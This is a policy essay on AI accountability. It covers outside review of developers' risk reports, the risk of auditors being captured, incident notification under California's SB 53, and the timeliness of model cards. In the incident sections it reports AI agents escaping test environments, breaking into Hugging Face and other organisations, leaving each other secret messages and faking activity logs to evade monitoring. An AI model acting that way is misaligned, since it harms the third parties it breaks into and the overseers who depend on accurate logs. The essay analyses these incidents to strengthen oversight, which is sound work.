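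The survey had other problems. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had believed the chance was 40%. The title and wording also hinted at the expected answer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The review relied instead on METR's own tests and on the absence of credible reports, months after release, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. Evidence from the months after release wasn't available at launch, so if Anthropic had needed METR's approval before launching, it would probably have had to do more testing first.

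The reviews also come late. METR published its criticism of the February report on 8 May, and the review did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), its reviews of two sections of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November, the second four days before Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the October review as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low.

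### Problems outside the document

A reader with the full text can judge the developer's redactions but may not learn about information that was never in the document. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out all the other private information the company had shared during the Opus 4.6 review.

Anthropic's February report did not treat the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers as a source of risk, an omission that no review of redactions would have found. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on those platforms. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there, according to a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The internal setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the traffic did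 not reach Anthropic's monitoring systems. Anthropic discovered the fault only in April. When it later searched the conversations, it found no clearly malicious use. Finding the fault earlier would have required someone who could test whether the filters were on.

For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. The model's review described the report as mostly candid but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that the report omitted the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Checking for omissions this way takes little effort, and it worked at least once. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its documents and decided whether to publish the result, so this check can't replace an independent reader.

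### Who could stop publication

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before publication. For the trial report, METR understood this informally as a check for leaks, and Anthropic changed nothing. For the two 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 and the February report, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. METR reworded one minor point in the first review to reveal less about the model's training and redacted nothing in the second.

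A veto can distort the record even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer may soften passages to avoid one. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had disappeared. That gives some protection against a full veto, but less against softening.

METR has since obtained better terms for its joint risk assessment of four developers, under which the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a meaningful improvement but acknowledges that the trial was not designed to provide robust accountability.

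In a later assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw internal metrics on model training, figures on computing power, benchmark results and forecasts, and had access to staff interviews. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic cut much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. A German version of the report, republished in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

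Others need to see some of the evidence to check an outside reader's conclusion. The reader's contract should therefore protect the right to publish not only the conclusion but also a minimum amount of evidence, such as the result of each main test and whether it counts for or against the conclusion. METR did part of this with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

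### Who picks and pays the auditor

METR reviews at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic could withdraw. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company's current policy only promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. METR raises its own money, including commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client, which would be harder for a commercial auditor.

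The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026 would have more continuous access. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. An evaluator inside the company could test the filters directly and ask about a survey while the staff who ran it were still working on the launch. But the promises are voluntary, so the company can still choose its evaluator and negotiate what the public may read. METR's autumn assessment, which began before the pledge, shows how much a company can cut even after granting unusual access.

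The White House accord of 29 September is broader but also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A board committee is a useful reader because it can order management to fix problems. But it owes its loyalty to the company, so an audit that only the committee sees does little for regulators or customers. No court can enforce the accord against a signatory that hires a lenient auditor.

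Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is too slow to check each system card before a newer model replaces the one it describes. It is better suited to checking whether a company consistently keeps a redaction log that matches the cuts in its published documents, runs the tests its framework requires, and reports bad results. For that, the auditor needs the raw test records as well as the documents the company chose to write.

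Two California bills from 2025 approach the choice of auditor differently. In its original form, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to submit to an audit, but also a reason to look for the most lenient body. The attorney general would have to withdraw approval from bodies that certify too easily. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it. A register makes it easier to discipline a bad auditor, although the company being audited may still pick and pay a sympathetic one.

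### The objection from auditor capture

Critics of private auditing argue that auditors come to serve the companies they audit. A company can replace an auditor who gives it a bad report, and auditors know this. Auditors may also hope for jobs at the company or come to share its assumptions. The result could be worse than having no audit, since an auditor's signature makes a weak report more reassuring.

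There is good evidence for this outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

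METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it also agreed with the main conclusion of every Anthropic report whose review is described here, and it depends on Anthropic for access. That agreement may be correct, since no catastrophe followed and METR had its own test results. Still, outsiders can't easily tell a fair reviewer of a low-risk model from one that disputes details and always accepts the conclusion.

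The Gujarat reforms suggest a solution, but only part of it would work for AI audits. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor's next contract would not depend on writing a favourable report. Random assignment would be harder, because few groups have the skills to assess a frontier model, and some of their staff may have worked for the developers. Repeating measurements works well for things that can be counted, such as survey answers, missing tests and unlabeled cuts, but less well for a judgement like "very low risk", on which two honest experts can disagree.

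A second auditor would still help. In the public benchmark results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some of those gaps come from different test settings, so disagreement doesn't prove bias, but it does give the regulator a specific number to ask about.

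Developers object that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The concern is reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The most dangerous material can stay on the developer's premises, where the auditor reads it under supervision, but the developer should not choose which pages the auditor sees.

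## Notifying those affected by an incident

A company whose servers a model has broken into needs to know at once which passwords to change, whereas an auditor can spend weeks on a document. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Even a 24-hour deadline for notice would have been too slow to prevent that, but notice can still help a victim shut off stolen access and warn its own customers.

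### The procedure and its clocks

Each step of the response needs its own starting event, because the developer learns different things at different times.

| Step | What the developer does | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spots that a model has acted outside its permitted environment, and stops it | The model's first unauthorised action |
| Identify | Traces the addresses, accounts and passwords the model used to their owners | The first alert or staff report that gives reason for suspicion |
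| Notify | Sends each owner a short private notice | The moment the developer can name an organisation that may be affected |
| Report | Files with the regulator | Under SB 53, the discovery of a critical safety incident |
| Publish | Issues a short statement, then a full report | The notice to the victim, which gets a few days to secure its systems first |

SB 53 sets only the reporting deadline. The other deadlines are suggestions for a developer's own plan or for a future rule. A developer should notify people once it believes they may be affected, because if it waits until it is certain, it could spend weeks investigating while a stolen password still works.

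### What SB 53 counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
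- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

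Legislators narrowed an earlier draft of the law by dropping its audit requirement and limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

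A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

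The 24-hour rule is weaker than it sounds because it applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model belonging to Larch, the invented company, escapes from a test and gets into the system that controls a hospital's drug pumps, and Larch notices before anyone is hurt. Patients are in imminent danger, but loss of control qualifies only once it has caused death or injury. Unless the model also deceived Larch in the way the law describes, SB 53 does not require Larch to notify anyone. Larch would presumably call the hospital anyway, but a reporting law should not depend on the company's goodwill.

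SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to notify the victim. The reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the emergency office or the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Victims and other members of the public can file reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

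### How long notice took in 2026

Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July saying that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already gone to law enforcement and did not know who was responsible. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day, not yet knowing that its own models had carried it out. On 19 July, OpenAI found that models had broken into part of its internal infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

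Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident Reuters later linked to OpenAI. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball lists government websites in Australia and the United States among those OpenAI's models accessed without permission. The Australian case involved the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

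| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July (internal break-in); 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI; full report 26 August |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | Exact date unknown; public by 2 October |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April; exact dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
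| Gemini test (Google) | May; day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| German website (OpenAI) | May; day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, by Reuters |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, which is far too long for anyone who needed to check what the model had accessed. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to report it unless they know when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI gave notice in two days if it found the breach on 8 September, but waited almost three months if it found it in June. A deadline that runs from discovery treats these cases very differently, so a notice should always state when the breach happened and when the company discovered it.

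The delay in the Hugging Face case also depends on whether it is counted from the attack or from its discovery. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack, citing the Wall Street Journal. The delay was about a day if counted from 19 July, when OpenAI found the break-in on its own systems. Most of the ten days passed before then, while nobody at OpenAI had connected the attack to its models.

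OpenAI might have made the connection sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Mission Local reports that OpenAI first detected irregular activity in May. If such signs don't count as "discovering" an incident, a developer can keep the notification clock from starting by ignoring its alarms. A better rule would start the clock when the developer discovered the incident or reasonably should have.

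The outside review did not settle what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but the reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or whether its safeguards had worked. They also looked only at a period that began after the May warnings and ended on 13 July. Mission Local says this period began on 26 June, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says 7 July.

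### Why the Hugging Face attack reportedly triggered no duty

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His claim is well supported for three of the four parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|
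| Weights | No reported death or injury, which the law requires even if someone steals the weights | No |
| Catastrophe | A cyberattack by agents that had evaded control, but no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no reported death or injury followed | No |
| Deception | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

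Faking activity logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The attack happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and, as far as its published account shows, did not set out to test whether they would falsify their logs. The exception therefore may not apply, although Mission Local's summary describes the law as covering incidents outside any evaluation.

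The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow's office could reasonably say no, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and the damage was a tiny fraction of what the law defines as catastrophic. But this part of the definition concerns risk and doesn't require actual harm. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company without OpenAI noticing, which is at least some evidence that a worse attack could succeed. The statute doesn't specify how much of an increase is material. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides an incident doesn't qualify, the emergency office may never hear about it.

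A spokesperson for the office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, since an office that receives a report for every minor incident will have trouble finding the serious ones. But the threshold is too high because it leaves out the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

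State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, but his powers to investigate do not fill the gap in the reporting duty.

### OpenAI's request to cover models in training

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI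 also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security.

SB 53 already covers some incidents that happen before a model is released, so the gap that OpenAI wanted to close is narrower than it may seem. The law's definition of an incident doesn't mention deployment, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A death caused by a model during testing is therefore covered if the model is a frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through its first training run may not have reached that total. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so the definition should cover most large models that are nearly ready for release.

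Lowering the harm threshold would therefore help more than adding the word "training". OpenAI's definition would lower it, because it requires neither an injury nor a billion-dollar loss. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents reached internal datasets and credentials. The monitoring duty would also help, since a deadline that runs from discovery is of little use if the developer isn't looking for incidents.

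The definition OpenAI proposed for the law is still narrower than the one it now uses for its own notices. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 third parties by 30 September. It notified organisations if a model had bypassed their security controls, might have impaired the availability of an online service, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services through misaligned behaviour. If a model knocked a hospital's website offline without reading any confidential data, the incident would qualify for a notice but fall outside the proposed legal definition. The request, as The Next Web describes it, also does not include a duty to tell the victim. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

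Most of the public criticism concerned OpenAI's motives. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, called OpenAI's account of that support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave a cynical reading in which OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hack and then take credit for restraint. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. These are good reasons to read the proposal closely, but a self-interested company can still propose a useful amendment. The proposal's narrow definition and lack of notice to victims are more serious problems.

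The request also came late, ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. Legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on the last day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026) describes children's online safety as prominent in the final week. No amendment to SB 53 of the kind OpenAI sought appears to have passed, and Mission Local still described the gap as open in September. On 4 September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws called on companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. They said the agreement should not replace government action.

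Newsom's office told critics that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. The law provides for a yearly review, but the Assembly committee's analysis says the review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not list the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack.

### Is fast notice reckless?

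Developers can reasonably object to tight deadlines because in the first days of an investigation they know little, and some of what they believe is wrong. A hasty notice could blame the wrong party, alarm customers needlessly, or describe a flaw that other attackers can use.

Hugging Face's disclosures are a good test of this objection. Its 16 July notice said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and some service credentials, and that it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. A technical account followed on 27 July. According to the blogger Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets. On 30 July, it also corrected what it had said about outside parties, making clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, had played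 no part in OpenAI's deployment. Dubach thinks the first notice expressed the right level of certainty. The later corrections suggest that a detailed account can be unreliable even after an eleven-day wait, and that a short notice contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

OpenAI's explanation changed too. MeriTalk reports that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A first notice should therefore say what the model did and leave the reasons for later. Larch could send something like this to a company that its model had broken into:

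> On 3 June, between 02:10 and 05:40 UTC, an AI model we were testing logged in to your file server using the account "backup". It opened at least 40 files. We do not yet know whether it copied them. We discovered this at 09:15 today, 4 June, and have cut off the model's internet access. Please change that account's password now and keep your server logs from 1 June onwards. Our security lead is available at any hour on the number below. We will write again by 6 June, even if we have learned nothing new.

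An outsider couldn't learn how to repeat the attack from this notice, and the recipient can act on it even if some of Larch's other assumptions are wrong. The request to keep the logs also helps Larch, because the victim may hold the only independent record of what the model did. OpenAI benefited from contacting a victim early in July. It learned who had attacked Hugging Face only because it asked for help with the credentials before it understood what had happened.

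Including exploitable details in a notice is a bigger problem when the same flaw affects many organisations. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability against Hugging Face, according to KTVU. Sending a full description of such a flaw to 100 companies would almost certainly leak it. As with the browser flaws that Astra found, only the software's maintainer needs those details. The other recipients need temporary protection, such as switching off the affected feature.

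A private notice also lets the victim decide whether to identify itself. OpenAI said in September that it would generally withhold recipients' names when necessary to protect them, but that they were free to disclose the incidents. But embarrassed victims may stay silent and leave others exposed to the same problem. OpenAI partly solved this by publishing the kinds of behaviour it had found without naming the victims. The behaviour included using publicly exposed passwords, inserting commands into websites, and "agent spam", in which models posted messages on public wikis that someone had to clean up.

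Notices can still become so frequent that people ignore them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had said the review would take months. A wiki that received some unwanted posts should get a different letter from a government department that had an intruder. Putting the severity and the most urgent action in the subject line would help a busy security team sort the notices.

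A developer may be tempted to stop after issuing a short notice, which is a poor substitute for a full report. When OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, it promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". Three days later, executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and OpenAI still gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, along with the 91-page study by METR and Redwood. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published the same day, said that the main driver of the attack was an internal-only research model running under reduced safeguards. Other developers running similar tests could have used that warning in July. If OpenAI had set a date for the full report and promised an interim version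 in case the investigation ran over, it could have kept checking the details without leaving those developers to guess.

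## Checking that documents were published on time, complete and unaltered

OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack and its full report are both dated, so anyone can measure the gap between them. Outsiders can run several checks like this using only public pages, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit by access to private information. They can find out whether a developer published a document for a model, how long after release it appeared, what it leaves out and whether its text has since changed. These checks can't establish that the tests behind a document were sound, but they require few resources and don't need the developer's permission.

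### Does a document exist?

A checker first writes down which models the developer's promise covers. The checker then looks for a document that names the model in question on the launch page, in the developer's list of system cards and in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. A checker who finds nothing asks the company and keeps its answer.

The dispute over GPT-4.1 began when OpenAI launched the model on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as quoted by AllSides (2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) gives OpenAI's fuller reason, which was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI had decided not to publish a safety report for this model at all, rather than to publish one later.

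OpenAI's reason is partly convincing, because a weaker model is less likely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability. But OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, so customers had a reason to switch to it. They could not have learned from a card for o3 how often GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests or how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) work on it. An outsider can establish from web pages that OpenAI published no card, but deciding whether it owed one requires interpreting what its 2023 White House promise meant by "significant" new models.

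A developer can also publish safety information about one model in another model's card. OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026. A week later it added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Someone who searched only for a Luna card could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had published nothing about Luna. The card's cover date of 3 September doesn't apply to the appendices, so the checker has to take their dates from the change log.

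### How late was it?

Measuring a delay requires a release date and a document date, each supported by evidence from someone other than the developer. The release date is the day people outside the company first got access, confirmed by a news report. The document date is the one printed on the document, checked against an archived copy or an article noting that the document was still missing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as a "preview". On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) called the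 six-page card "meager" and "worrisome".

In the card, Google explained that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report came out in late June. Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", but set no dates by which to judge whether they were late.

In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promise it had made at the Seoul summit. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its reports, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. In the statement as Nolan quotes it,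 Google doesn't say whether the institute tested the model before the public could use it.

The lawmakers had the better argument about previews, because people can misuse a preview just as they can misuse a finished product. Calling a model a preview is still a fair way to warn users that it may change.

xAI's Grok 4 may have gone without a model card for longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company released it on the night of 9 July 2025, and Willison (2025) noticed the next day that it had no card. It still had none on 17 July, when *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) covered the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", 42 days after release. An earlier version may have been published before then, so the delay was between eight and 42 days.

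Futurism reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, had criticized xAI for failing to assess safety before deployment and document the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks may well have been right, but without a card, readers in July could not check.

| Model | Public release | Safety document | Delay | Company's reason |
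|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025, as a preview | Short card on 16 April; longer report in late June | About three weeks to the card | The full report follows general availability |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Never published | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card last updated 20 August | 8 to 42 days | No clear public reason |

Fortune noted another case that year, in which OpenAI published its card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool. But xAI published on time in November. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day the company launched the model.

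Delays like these affect a minority of the results that companies eventually report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) collected published results from developers' own tests for issues such as bias, and found that developers had reported 1,302 (87%) at release and 191 (13%) afterwards. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but such reports can come after most users have chosen a model. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after release. The 87% also overstates developers' punctuality because it leaves out every test that a company never reported.

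The same check on five releases from the second half of 2026 gives better results:

| Model | First access for outsiders | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July (Cursor users); 9 July (public) | 14 July | Five or six days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | Online by 13 August | One day at most |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September | None |
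| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Online by 11 November | Two days at most |

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) independently confirms Astra's release date and adds that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) likewise confirms the release date of Grok 4.6, and explains that xAI had renamed itself SpaceXAI the month before. SpaceXAI also had its European Union paperwork ready on time. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it updated to cover Grok 4.6, is dated the day the model reached the European market.

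Grok 4.5 is the exception. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and the trade news site Forkast wrote that the model came without a model card, a system card or any safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. The delay was shorter than the one for Grok 4's card, but users of Cursor, a coding tool, had double their usual allowance of Grok 4.5 for the first week, and for most of that week they were trying out the model without any published safety results.

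This delay could also matter legally, because SB 53 now requires a transparency report at deployment. The dates alone don't prove a breach, because a developer can publish the required information without calling it a model card. A checker should first look for that information elsewhere on the company's site.

It is too early to credit the law for the better results. xAI had already published the Grok 4.1 card on time before SB 53 took effect, and five releases are too few to separate the law's effect from ordinary improvement.

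### What is missing?

A card published on launch day can still leave out the result that readers most need. A reviewer can check for gaps by listing what the card should contain, based on the developer's framework, its previous card and any law that applies. The reviewer can then mark each item as reported with a result and test settings, mentioned without them, or absent.

The Grok 4.5 card covers some items well. For cybersecurity, it reports the model's score with safeguards off (80.4% on a test of exploiting known software flaws) separately from its refusals of harmful requests, so readers can tell what the model could do if the safeguards failed. It also reports several biology tests.

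SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of hazardous biology as "sub-threshold" but doesn't give the threshold in that section. The omission matters because Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on a virology test with images, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic decided might cross its CB-1 threshold, scored 0.58 (58%) on what appears to be the same test. The companies may have run the test differently, and they are free to set different thresholds, but readers can't compare those thresholds when only one company has published its own.

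The card also reports that the model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests during jailbreak attempts. It doesn't give the number of attempts, and SpaceXAI says it updates the set of attacks continuously, so nobody could repeat the measurement. Other gaps are less certain. The table of contents has no heading for testing by outside safety groups, but a checker would need to search the full text before concluding that there was none. The section numbers jump from 2.7 to 2.9, which may be a numbering mistake or a sign that a coding test was deleted, and a checker could ask SpaceXAI about it.

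Researchers have run similar checks on many companies at once. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

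Only four of the 13 companies had evaluated their models' risks before release and reported the results at release. Some of the other nine may have run tests but kept the results private or published them late. Customers choosing a model from one of those nine companies on launch day did not have risk evaluation results.

The total score is less useful for judging safety documents. Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources that went into a model, such as training data and computing power. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet behind xAI's 14 points, gives the company no credit on the first indicator because it did not disclose how it acquired its data. That is a failure of transparency, but it has little bearing on whether xAI published its safety tests. The total also reflects the effort companies put into reporting, since those that wrote their own reports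 for the Index scored considerably higher. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including xAI and Anthropic.

The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, since companies in both editions also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and Amazon 2.

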